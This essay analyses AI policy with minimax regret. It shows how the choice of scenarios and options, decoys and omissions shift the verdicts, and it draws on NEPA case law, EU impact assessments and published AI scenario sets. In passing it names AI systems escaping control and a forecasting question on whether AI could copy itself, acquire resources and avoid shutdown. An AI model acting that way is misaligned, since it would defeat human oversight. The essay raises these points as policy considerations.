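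The lake study also kept its options fixed, so it did not test for decoys. McPhail and colleagues recommend repeating it with fewer options. A test of minimax regret also has to vary the options, because regret is measured against the best available option in each scenario.

The airport result probably applies better, though it comes from a single case. People arguing about AI mostly disagree about how wide a range of futures to consider, for example whether to include loss of control or a long stall in progress. Several of their proposals are also adaptive, such as building the tools for a slowdown now and using them only if AI proves dangerous. A narrow range of futures would undervalue such plans. But a wide range doesn't guarantee that they win, because they also need a warning that comes in time. Schiphol's planners can count aircraft, while researchers may have no equally reliable measure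 of how close an AI system is to escaping control.

An analyst could write the scenarios using the climate study's method, combining two answers to each of three questions: whether alignment is easy or hard, whether China would accept a deal, and whether a clear warning would precede a disaster. This gives eight scenarios, and a missing one is easier to notice than a story the analyst never thought of. Someone still has to choose the questions. Rennels and colleagues could calculate the best emissions policy for each scenario, but no model can do that for AI policy, so the options would still depend on people's proposals.

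### A procedure for testing the lists

Psychologists have a method for a very similar problem. Researchers make many small decisions before analyzing their data, such as which participants to exclude, and they often report only the result of the combination they chose. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) propose a *multiverse analysis*, in which researchers list the defensible choices at each step, drop combinations that contradict themselves, analyze the data under all the rest, and see which choices the conclusion depends on.

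Steegen and colleagues demonstrated this on a published claim that fertility during the menstrual cycle affects women's religiosity, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original researchers had found a statistically significant effect in their first study (p = 0.012). Steegen and colleagues identified five choices the researchers could reasonably have made differently, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile, or whether a woman who is dating one person counts as single. These choices gave 120 consistent combinations, and only 7 of them produced a significant effect. In the second study, 88 of 210 combinations did, and the result depended mainly on the definitions of fertile days and of being single.

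The method has since spread, and Short and colleagues (2026) have written a guide to it for several disciplines. Applied to a payoff table, the choices are which options and scenarios to list. The procedure has five steps:

1. The analyst publishes the payoff table, with a reason for each score, in a form that others can recalculate.
2. Each side names the scenarios and options that it thinks are missing. The analyst scores every new option in every scenario, including the scenarios its supporters would prefer to leave out.
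3. The analyst computes the verdict for every admissible combination of options and scenarios.
4. The analyst reports the switching values of the disputed payoffs.
5. The analyst names the entries on which the verdict depends and states how it depends on them.

A combination is admissible if someone could reasonably hold the view it represents. A menu without Global halt represents the view that rivals would never agree to one. A scenario set without the hazardous future represents the view, held by some opponents of a slowdown, that the danger is imaginary. Offering a joint slowdown with China while listing only futures in which China rejects every deal would make no sense. The analyst should drop that combination, as Steegen and colleagues dropped inconsistent ways of processing their data.

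Each set should contain at least two scenarios. With only one, there is no uncertainty, and the rule picks the best option for that future. For Dutch infrastructure planning, the government's economic policy bureau, CPB (2017), similarly recommends using at least two scenarios for the main uncertainty in a cost-benefit analysis and examining more extreme ones as well.

The number of combinations grows quickly. With k optional policies and m optional scenarios, there are

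2ᵏ × (2ᵐ − m − 1)

combinations if every set has at least two scenarios. Six optional policies and eight scenarios give 15,808. A computer can work through these almost instantly, so the real work is in the scoring. If two other policies are always on the menu, the analyst needs 64 payoffs, and the two sides may dispute most of them. When they can't agree on a score, the analyst can run the calculation with each side's number.

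An analyst could instead commit to one list before calculating anything, as scientists do when they preregister a study. This would prevent the analyst from choosing a list after seeing its verdict. But Steegen and colleagues point out that preregistration still shows the result of only one combination of choices, so readers can't tell whether another reasonable combination would have given a different answer.

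### The invented table in 16 versions

The invented AI table is small enough to show the whole calculation. Build fast and Restrict stay on every menu because the dispute is mainly between them. Global halt and All-out race can each be included or left out, which gives four menus. The benign, hazardous and rival futures form four sets of at least two scenarios. The table shows the verdict for each of the 16 combinations of menu and scenario set, with the gap between the winner's largest regret and the runner-up's (the winner's margin) in parentheses.

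| Added to Build fast and Restrict | Benign and hazardous | Benign and rival | Hazardous and rival | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Build fast (10) | Build fast (65) | Build fast (15) | Build fast (15) |
| Global halt | Restrict (20) | Build fast (65) | Restrict (15) | Restrict (15) |
| All-out race | Build fast (30) | All-out race (30) | Build fast (25) | Build fast (30) |
| Both | Build fast (10) | All-out race (30) | Restrict (5) | Build fast (10) |

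Build fast wins 10 cases, Restrict wins 4 and All-out race wins 2. Global halt never wins. Three conditions account for all 16 verdicts:

- If the hazardous future is off the list, the fastest plan on the menu wins, because it is the best plan in both remaining futures.
- If the hazardous future is on the list but Global halt is off the menu, Build fast wins.
- If both are on, Restrict wins, unless All-out race and the benign future are on as well. In that case Build fast wins.

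Adding All-out race to the options helps Build fast against Restrict only when the scenarios also include the benign future. In the rival future, adding it raises the best available payoff only from 60 to 70, which is not enough to rank Restrict below Build fast.

To find the decisive entries, the analyst can compare cases that differ in a single entry and count how often the verdict changes.

| Entry added | Comparisons | Verdict changes |
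|---|---|---|
| Hazardous future | 4 | 3 |
| Benign future | 4 | 1 |
| Rival future | 4 | 0 |
| Global halt | 8 | 4 |
| All-out race | 8 | 4 |

Global halt changes the verdict in four cases and is a decoy in all of them. All-out race also changes the verdict in four cases, as a decoy in two and as the winner in the other two. The changes where it wins are unobjectionable if the race is really possible, since a better option has become available.

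Adding the rival future never changes the verdict if the benign and hazardous futures are both on the list. This result depends on Restrict scoring −5 if a rival bids for the lead, a payoff that opponents of restriction have good reason to dispute. If Restrict scored below −20 there, adding the rival future would change the verdict from Restrict to Build fast when the menu includes Global halt but not All-out race. An opponent who wants the race with China to affect the verdict should therefore concentrate on showing how much a country would lose by restricting itself.

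With every listed scenario and option included, Build fast has a maximum regret of 80, only 10 points lower than Restrict's 90. Changing any one of four payoffs by more than 10 points in the right direction would put Restrict ahead.

| Disputed payoff | Score in the table | Restrict wins if the score is |
|---|---|---|
| Global halt if AI is hazardous | 80 | above 90 |
| All-out race if AI is benign | 130 | below 120 |
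| Build fast if AI is hazardous | 0 | below −10 |
| Restrict if AI is benign | 40 | above 50 |

Two of these four scores are for policies that supporters of Build fast or Restrict need not favor. Reporting them shows both sides where more evidence would be useful. For instance, if Global halt scored 95, Restrict would win all six cases that include both Global halt and the hazardous future, and the totals would change to 8 for Build fast, 6 for Restrict and 2 for All-out race.

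A government could use the result as a short conditional statement. On these payoffs, Restrict has the smallest maximum regret if AI might be hazardous and a global halt is achievable, unless an all-out race is also a real option and AI might be benign. A minister who reads this can see which factual questions to ask, such as whether other countries would join a halt. If the minister saw only the verdict from the full table, Build fast would seem best whatever the answers to those questions were.

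### Why the totals are not probabilities

Build fast wins 10 of the 16 cases, but that doesn't give it a 63 percent chance of being the right policy, because the cases are not equally plausible and nobody drew them at random. Someone certain that a global halt is impossible should look only at the eight cases without one, where Build fast wins seven and All-out race wins one. Someone certain that a halt is achievable and that AI might be hazardous should look at six cases, and Restrict wins four of those. Counting every case equally would bring back the arbitrary weights that people adopt minimax regret to avoid.

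Steegen and colleagues similarly warn that their own method does not measure the strength of the evidence. They allow that averaging the p-values could be a fair summary when all the choices seem plausible. That condition rarely holds in disputes over AI, because the two sides disagree about which futures and policies are plausible.

An analyst who needs a single answer could use the fullest list of scenarios and policies, although it would include every far-fetched one that anyone could propose. Its result is worth reporting, but only alongside the results from the other lists.

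An advocate can also slant the full set of cases in the test, for example by requesting several versions of the same entry. Suppose a supporter of Restrict asks for three global halts that start in different years but have identical payoffs, each of which can be included or left out. There are now 64 cases, and seven-eighths of the menus include at least one halt, compared with half before. Build fast and Restrict win 28 cases each and All-out race wins 8, so the copies have erased Build fast's lead without adding any information.

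Omitting an entry from the whole family can have an even larger effect. Adding the compromise policy from the earlier example, with payoffs of 70, 20 and 30 in the three futures, to each of the 16 cases changes most of the verdicts:

| Winner | Without the compromise | With the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 10 | 4 |
| Restrict | 4 | 0 |
| All-out race | 2 | 2 |
| Compromise | | 9 |
| Tie between Restrict and the compromise | | 1 |

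The original 16 cases left out the policy that would have won most often, even though they looked thorough. Running every combination of the listed entries can't identify missing ones.

Even requiring at least two scenarios per set affects the totals. Allowing sets with a single scenario would add 12 cases, and Build fast's share of the wins would fall from 63 to 50 percent. Global halt would win two cases, both with the hazardous future as the only scenario.

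The problem remains when a computer chooses the scenarios, because someone has to write the selection rule. Eker and Kwakkel (2017), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, developed a systematic way to pick a few scenarios from a large collection, again using the Lake Problem. They keep the scenarios in which every outcome falls in the worse half of its range, then select from these the group whose members differ most from one another. This suits their purpose of generating options that can cope with trouble, and they then test those options across a much broader range of scenarios.

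The same filter would be a poor way to choose scenarios for a regret table, because cautious options have their largest regrets in futures that go well. Applied to AI, it would probably remove the benign future. If all four original options were included, removing that future would change the verdict from Build fast to Restrict, even though the analyst had followed a neutral-looking rule.

Reporting the conditions for each verdict protects better than refining the count. The three identical halts change the totals, but Restrict still wins only when some halt is achievable and AI might be hazardous. An analyst can also group close variants into one entry, included or excluded as a whole, and list separately only those whose payoffs differ enough to change a verdict. Neither measure helps with an omission like the compromise policy, which enters the calculation only if somebody proposes it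 and the analyst agrees to score it.

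## Who should draw up the list, and can safeguards be gamed?

A government has to decide who can propose scenarios and options for the list and who can reject them. It could leave this to rival advocates, make it a legal duty of the agency that makes the decision, borrow a list from an independent body, or ask opponents to write one together. Each arrangement has been tried, mostly outside AI, and people have found ways to game each one.

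### Open rivalry between advocates

The simplest arrangement lets anyone add an entry to the list and relies on opponents to answer it. In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), the political scientist William Riker studied how people win by rearranging a choice without changing anyone's preferences. In one case, from the Roman Senate in the year 105, a consul had died, and nobody knew whether he had killed himself or his household had killed him. Some senators wanted to acquit his freedmen, some to banish them and some to execute them. Pliny the Younger favored acquittal, which had the most supporters but apparently not a majority. He got the Senate to count the three groups separately so that the two harsher ones could not combine. The leader of those who wanted executions then switched to banishment, his followers joined him, and banishment apparently won.

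Pliny's opponents could respond, so his maneuver failed. Riker still concluded that losers always have a reason to look for a new alternative or issue that will split the winners. In his main American example, antislavery politicians used the issue of slavery to break up the dominant Democratic coalition before the Civil War. Gerry Mackie reexamined such cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and found much less manipulation and instability than Riker had claimed. They disagree mainly about how often these moves succeed, since losers plainly do attempt them.

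Minimax regret makes the losers' task easier, because a decoy can change the verdict even if nobody supports it. The two sides can keep adding decoys with higher payoffs until someone limits which payoffs count as credible. Suppose that, in the full invented table, a referee allows payoffs of up to 140 in the benign future, both sides add decoys with the highest payoffs allowed, and these decoys do too badly in other futures to win. The limit in the hazardous future then determines which of the original options wins.

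| Highest payoff allowed if hazardous | Largest regret of Build fast | Largest regret of Restrict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | 100 | Build fast |
| 105 | 105 | 100 | Restrict |

A referee who only meant to keep out fantasies would in effect have chosen the policy.

*Competition in Persuasion* (2017), by Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica, examines when competition among persuaders helps the listener. In its model, each persuader chooses what evidence to gather but can't lie about the results, and a rational listener sees everything. The paper shows that more competition need not reveal more information. Competition is guaranteed to reveal at least as much as collusion only if each persuader, whatever the others disclose, could alone bring about any more informative outcome. For example, if two persuaders each hold one of two pieces of evidence that make sense only together, each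 may stay silent because the other does.

AI policy often fails this condition. A company can test an unreleased model, but its critics may have no access to it and so can't produce the missing evidence. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would help here. The condition is easier to meet for the lists, since anyone can name a missing future. But naming a future isn't evidence, and the model's guarantee doesn't cover the payoffs advocates then assign to that future.

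Opposed advocates can also both benefit from leaving an option off the list. The compromise policy from the earlier example would beat both Build fast and Restrict, so neither camp gains by proposing it, and they could debate for months without mentioning it. Inviting a third group that wants the compromise would help more than giving the first two more time.

Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam are more pessimistic in *Using Models to Persuade* (2021). In their model, persuaders offer competing explanations of facts everyone already has, and the listener adopts whichever one makes those facts look most likely. A false explanation can beat the true one by fitting the past too closely. Suppose an AI system has a 70 percent chance of passing any safety test, and it passes seven of ten. The true explanation gives that exact sequence of passes and failures a probability of about 0.2 percent.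 An explanation invented afterward, with a reason for each result, can give it a probability of 100 percent.

In their model, competition pushes persuaders toward explanations that fit so well that the facts hardly move anyone, and listeners stay close to their initial beliefs. People may be less gullible than this, particularly experts who know about overfitting. Still, the model shows a weakness in letting each camp write its own scenarios, because a vivid story that accounts for every recent event may be no better at predicting the next one. A referee could require each camp to predict the following year's events, which would test its explanations but not their claims about a catastrophe that has never occurred.

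### A legal duty to consider alternatives

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970, is probably the longest-running attempt to make governments write down options they may not like. It requires US federal agencies to study the effects of major projects and the alternatives to them. An agency publishes its analysis in an environmental impact statement, and opponents can sue if it is inadequate. The law does not require the agency to choose any particular alternative.

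Agencies soon found that the statement's description of a project's purpose mattered more than the list of alternatives. An alternative that doesn't serve the purpose is not reasonable, so the agency doesn't have to study it in depth. In the leading case, the city of Toledo wanted to expand an airport for Burlington Air Express, a cargo company that had looked at 17 sites in four states. The Federal Aviation Administration defined its goal as helping to launch a cargo hub in Toledo to boost the local economy. That excluded every airport outside the area, including the one Burlington was already using. The agency studied only two options in depth, approving the plan and doing nothing.

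Clarence Thomas, writing for a divided appeals court in *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey* (1991), upheld this choice of options. "The goals of an action delimit the universe of the action's reasonable alternatives," he wrote. He warned agencies against setting goals so narrow that only one option could meet them, which would make the study a "foreordained formality", or so broad that the options become endless. He had a point about the second danger, since an agency licensing a reactor in Vermont can't evaluate every other way of supplying electricity. But within months, the lawyer Peter Kirsch and the law student Conrad Rippy objected that the decision seemed to allow a narrower range of options than the existing rules and earlier cases did (Kirsch and Rippy 1991).

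Six years later, another appeals court took a harder line. The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to supply water to itself and a neighboring rural water district. The Army Corps of Engineers accepted that the purpose was to find one source for both, so it never studied giving each its own, though an existing pipeline ran only seven miles from Marion's treatment plant. The court canceled the dam's permit. In *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers*, Richard Cudahy (1997) wrote that an agency could evade the law by contriving "a purpose so slender" that it excluded competing alternatives by definition.

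Cudahy conceded that a single source was maybe, even probably, the best solution, but he objected that nobody could know until the Corps had looked. He presumed that the failure was inadvertent, although an earlier judge had pointed out the same omission. Courts can therefore correct a list without proof that anyone meant to rig it.

A recent case from Alaska shows how a forecast can limit the list of options, just as a stated purpose can. The Forest Service planned to enlarge the visitor facilities at the Mendenhall Glacier near Juneau, and compared six versions of the plan with doing nothing. All six were based on 2 percent annual growth in visitors. Each would expand the main visitor area to handle 15, 20 or 30 years of that growth, raising its capacity from about 545,000 visits a season to 752,000, 830,000 or 999,000. At 1 percent a year, 30 years of growth would require a capacity of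 only about 734,000, roughly the smallest expansion on the list.

The Forest Service called the 2 percent figure an estimated fact. Katharine Miller, a local resident without a lawyer, sued the agency in *Miller v. U.S. Forest Service* (2025). A federal district judge in Alaska called the figure a policy choice, because so many people could visit only if the agency issued more permits to commercial operators. The agency had treated something partly under its own control as a scenario, and so left out the option of limiting visitors.

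Her victory changed less than she wanted. In May 2026 the court let the plan stand while the agency clarified its purpose and considered a range of growth projections, according to KTOO's *Federal court decides not to scrap Mendenhall Glacier Visitor Center improvement plan* (2026). The agency could not raise the cap on visitors in the meantime. The court agreed there was a "serious possibility" that the agency would reach the same decision, because the center was already overcrowded.

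The duty has weakened since 2025. President Trump withdrew the 1977 order behind the government-wide rules for these studies, and the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the repeal of those rules final in January. Agencies now follow their own procedures. The statute still requires a reasonable range of feasible alternatives, but only those that "meet the purpose and need of the proposal", as quoted in Wedeking's *The U.S. Supreme Court Tames the NEPA Beast* (2025). The method agencies used to shorten their lists is therefore part of the statute itself.

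In May 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to defer to agencies, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway in Utah. Under the decision, courts must not "micromanage" which alternatives an agency analyzes, according to Global ELR's *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026). *NEPA Without CEQ* (2026) explains that judges can still ask whether the agency addressed feasible alternatives at all. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises developers, reviewed dozens of later rulings in *One Year After Seven County* (2026) and found that agencies had won more than 80 percent of them. The Mendenhall case was one of the exceptions. Courts now seem likely to catch an agency that assumes its own conclusion, but much less likely to catch one that picks a convenient range of alternatives.

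An agency could use the same maneuver under a similar duty for AI policy. If it described its purpose as keeping the American lead in AI, it could dismiss a joint slowdown with China without scoring it. If it described its purpose as preventing superintelligence, it could dismiss building fast. A purpose such as gaining the benefits of AI while limiting the risk of catastrophe would keep both options in the analysis. Opponents would need a chance to contest the purpose before the analysis began, because the payoff table would leave out any option already dismissed.

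The European Commission relies on internal review instead of lawsuits. Under its guidelines, officials should compare a major proposal with a baseline of no new policy and with realistic alternatives, and explain why they discarded other options early. A Regulatory Scrutiny Board, made up of Commission officials and outside experts, reads the draft assessment and can send it back. In its annual reports, the board has repeatedly complained about narrow ranges of options and about assessments in which only the preferred option was realistic.

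The board did send back the assessment for the European Union's AI Act. It gave a negative opinion in December 2020 and a positive one the following March, after officials had substantially revised the document. The published version compared five options:

- a voluntary labeling scheme;
- separate rules for particular sectors;
- binding rules for high-risk AI only;
- the same rules plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI;
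- binding rules for all AI.

The Commission chose the fourth, which sat between a weak measure and a very burdensome one, much like Kissinger's Option Two. That doesn't mean the others were included only for show, since many companies preferred voluntary measures. The larger constraint was Ursula von der Leyen's promise of AI legislation, made before she became president of the Commission in 2019. After that promise, officials were unlikely to recommend doing nothing, whatever the comparison showed.

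The board can quickly force officials to rewrite an assessment without a lawsuit, which is an advantage over the American system. But it belongs to the Commission, whose proposals it reviews, and the Commission can skip the assessment when it considers a proposal urgent. Almost every AI policy proposal can be called urgent, so this exception could exempt most of them from assessment.

### Independent scenario sets for AI

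An agency could avoid suspicion by using scenarios that somebody else wrote for general use. The fullest such set is the five that Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) published in *Advanced AI* for the Centre for Future Generations: the Plateau, in which progress stalls; Big AI, in which a few companies dominate; Diplomacy; Arms Race; and Take-off, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Most of the scenarios have two possible endings. The Plateau, for example, leads either to a calm period of cheap and useful AI or to a wave of cyberattacks.

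The Centre for Future Generations explains in unusual detail how it built its scenarios. Its staff listed 25 factors that might shape the future of AI and kept the nine they considered most independent of one another. The nine included whether AI automates its own research, whether a reliable alignment method exists, and whether countries sign a safety agreement. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations. The staff discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these after consulting about 20 experts.

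They excluded experts with direct ties to industry, which protects the set against commercial influence but not against a shared outlook. The experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, as well as Davidson, but no one who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. The Centre acknowledges that some perspectives may be underrepresented. An opponent of a slowdown could fairly ask for a second group to repeat the filtering.

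The staff left out futures with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely", but because they thought misuse more relevant to policy. This omission can change which policy minimax regret favors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that allowing such models scores 90 without large-scale misuse and 20 with it, while restricting them scores 50 either way. If the list contains only the future with misuse, restriction wins with no regret. Adding the missing future raises restriction's largest regret to 40, so allowing the models wins because its largest regret is 30. The staff also removed any arms race in which AI does not automate its own research, although some opponents of a slowdown would expect a race over much weaker AI.

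These choices make sense for the Centre's purpose of preparing policymakers for trouble. They become a problem only when an analyst reuses the scenarios in a calculation that should also include futures in which caution is a mistake.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, takes a simpler approach in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026). Its scenarios vary how fast capabilities advance, from a stall to an acceleration. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on this work. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and some 30 countries and several international organizations nominated its advisory panel. Governments therefore had much more say over who took part than they did at the Centre, and the report had to satisfy readers with very different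 policies.

The OECD's scenarios are so broad that they leave open the main question in the dispute over a slowdown, which is whether fast progress would turn out benign or hazardous. Both futures in the invented table therefore fit inside the same OECD scenario. An analyst who gave each scenario a single payoff would have to average the two futures, which would hide the regret in each. Splitting each scenario by whether alignment is easy or hard would fix this, but the analyst would then be writing new scenarios and would lose the protection that borrowed scenarios offer.

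The sets are also less independent than their covers suggest. Dexter Docherty and Hamish Hobbs, who have both worked on foresight at the OECD, contributed to the Centre's project. Such overlap is natural in a small field and probably improved the work, but it makes agreement between the two lists weaker evidence that they are complete.

None of these bodies has published a table of how rival policies perform across its scenarios. The Centre compares its scenarios on the size of the largest AI training run and the automation of AI research. It also recommends policies, but a regret calculation would need a score for each policy in every scenario. The International AI Safety Report avoids recommending policies. This helps to keep so many governments involved, and asking the same experts to score pausing AI development against racing ahead might end the cooperation that makes their scenarios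 credible.

### Joint work by opponents

A government could have the opponents write a list together instead of borrowing a neutral one. *Climate policy decision making in contexts of deep uncertainty* (Workman, Darch and colleagues, 2021) describes how this could work for carbon removal. It uses Robust Decision Making, the RAND method for testing policies against many futures. Participants first agree on goals, possible policies and uncertainties. Analysts then simulate combinations of policies across a wide range of futures and show the participants where each combination fails. The participants weigh the trade-offs and revise the policies, starting again if necessary.

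Workman and colleagues argue that this removes the ability to "cherry pick solution sets", because everyone sees the bad results along with the good ones. They concede that it may need more resources than ordinary modeling. Their framework and worked illustration give good reason to try the method, but little evidence that a determined advocate couldn't game it.

There is little evidence that similar exercises have lasting effects. In *Making scenario interventions matter*, Cairns and Wright cite a review of 23 participatory projects that found signs of an impact more than a year later in only two, though some of the others may have had effects that nobody recorded. Cairns and Wright also note that powerful people who did not take part can block whatever the participants decide, and may work against the exercise in private while supporting it in public.

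Organizers also decide who participates. *Stakeholder inclusion in scenario planning* (Andersen, Hansen and Selin, 2021) reviews 30 articles, the only ones among 198 found in a search on participation and scenarios that described European projects in enough detail. It distinguishes between inviting everyone with an interest in the issue and inviting those who can help the project succeed. An organizer who follows the second principle might leave out the most stubborn opponents, who are the most likely to raise an uncomfortable scenario.

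In a joint exercise on AI, the powerful participants would probably be the large developers and the governments that depend on them. They know things about unreleased models that the others don't, and they can threaten to leave. If every entry needs unanimous consent, that threat is enough to keep a pause off the list. A better rule would let any participant add an entry with a written reason, let nobody remove one, and record objections as alternative scores. The developers could still leave, but the list would stay the same.

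**Adversarial collaboration** is a stricter version of joint work, in which people who disagree design a study that could settle their dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute tried it on AI risk in 2023, and Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues describe the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven people who were concerned about an existential catastrophe from AI and 11 skeptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, took part in eight weeks of discussion. In that time, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent.

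The participants also looked for questions that events by 2030 could settle and that would bring their views closer together. The best one they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap between their views. Much of their disagreement seemed to come from broader views about how quickly the world changes and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs.

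This result is poor for anyone hoping to agree on probabilities, but more encouraging for minimax regret, which doesn't need them. The two groups were far closer in their long-run forecasts, putting the chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40 and 30 percent. People with such views could probably agree that a hazardous future belongs on the list, even if they argued about when it might arrive. Agreeing on the scores would be harder. No comparable experiment has asked opponents to fill in a payoff table, but eight weeks of argument barely moved the forecasts, which suggests that the two sides would still disagree about the numbers in many cells.

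### False balance, delay, money and secrecy

Giving both camps equal space can make a weak claim look strong. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that just over half of the articles they sampled from leading US newspapers gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contributed to global warming and the view that it was entirely natural. Scientists were far less evenly divided. Minimax regret makes the problem worse, because once a far-fetched scenario is on the list, it counts as much as a likely one.

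Proposed entries therefore need to pass some test for admission. A referee could require a causal story, an estimate that others can check, and support from at least one qualified person outside the camp that proposed the entry. This would keep out invented entries, but it would also favor established opinion. Early warnings about AI taking over its own development, for example, might have failed such a test a decade ago. Publishing the rejected entries with the verdicts they would have produced reduces the damage from a wrong exclusion, and it takes almost no extra work once someone has scored them.

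American experience strongly supports the objection about delay. The dispute over Marion's water supply had lasted eight years when the appeals court ruled, and the town still had no new source. The review of the Utah railway ran to 3,600 pages, and an appeals court still found it deficient. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the *Seven County* decision, complained of "delay upon delay", as the ABA Journal reported. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which supports the decision, argues that lower courts had turned a procedural duty into a tool for defeating projects. Opponents of a dam or a railway can win by asking for one more alternative, even if they don't expect it to change the analysis.

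Who gains from delay in AI policy depends on what companies may do in the meantime. A dam can't be built until it has a permit, but companies keep training models while officials study a slowdown, so requests for more analysis would help supporters of speed. Those requests would help supporters of restriction if the law barred more capable models until the study was complete. A fixed deadline limits both tactics. In 2023, Congress set a deadline for environmental impact statements, generally two years, and limited most of them to 150 pages. Two years is far too long for frontier AI, but officials could publish a first table within weeks and add entries at fixed intervals.

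Money affects who can propose entries and defend them. Miller won without a lawyer, which shows that an outsider with a good argument can sometimes succeed, but hers is a single case, and few people would spend more than a year suing over a visitor center. An AI company can hire economists to score twenty scenarios while a small advocacy group struggles to write one. Canada's federal assessment agency pays part of some participants' costs, and a government could do the same here. It could also employ analysts to turn anyone's rough proposal into a complete row or column, so that the quality of the idea mattered more than the size of the proposer's staff.

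Well-funded groups can also flood a process with submissions. When the Council on Environmental Quality invited comments on repealing its rules, it received about 108,000, of which some 90,000 were form letters and only 457 were unique. It made no changes in response. Counting submissions rewards whoever organizes the largest campaign, but officials can instead ignore the copies and read only for new arguments. This suits a regret table, where a future needs to be listed only once, though it gives officials discretion over what counts as new.

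Some options can't appear on a public list. Plan B in *AI 2040* and the deterrence strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues both involve sabotage, and a government would not publish what its cyber forces can do to a rival's data centers. A secret option can still change the benchmark and so the verdict, and the public wouldn't know why. Officials could also cite a secret option that didn't exist or would never work.

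Reviewers with security clearances could run the calculation with the classified entries and report whether the verdict changed. The choice of reviewers would then matter a great deal. In 1976 the Central Intelligence Agency gave outside experts, known as Team B, access to secret intelligence so that they could challenge its estimates of Soviet power. Most members of the group studying Soviet strategic aims already believed the agency was underestimating the threat. Anne Hessing Cahn found in *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993) that the group had expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it had 235. A cleared panel on AI would need both supporters and opponents of a slowdown, because outsiders could not add a scenario that the panel had missed.
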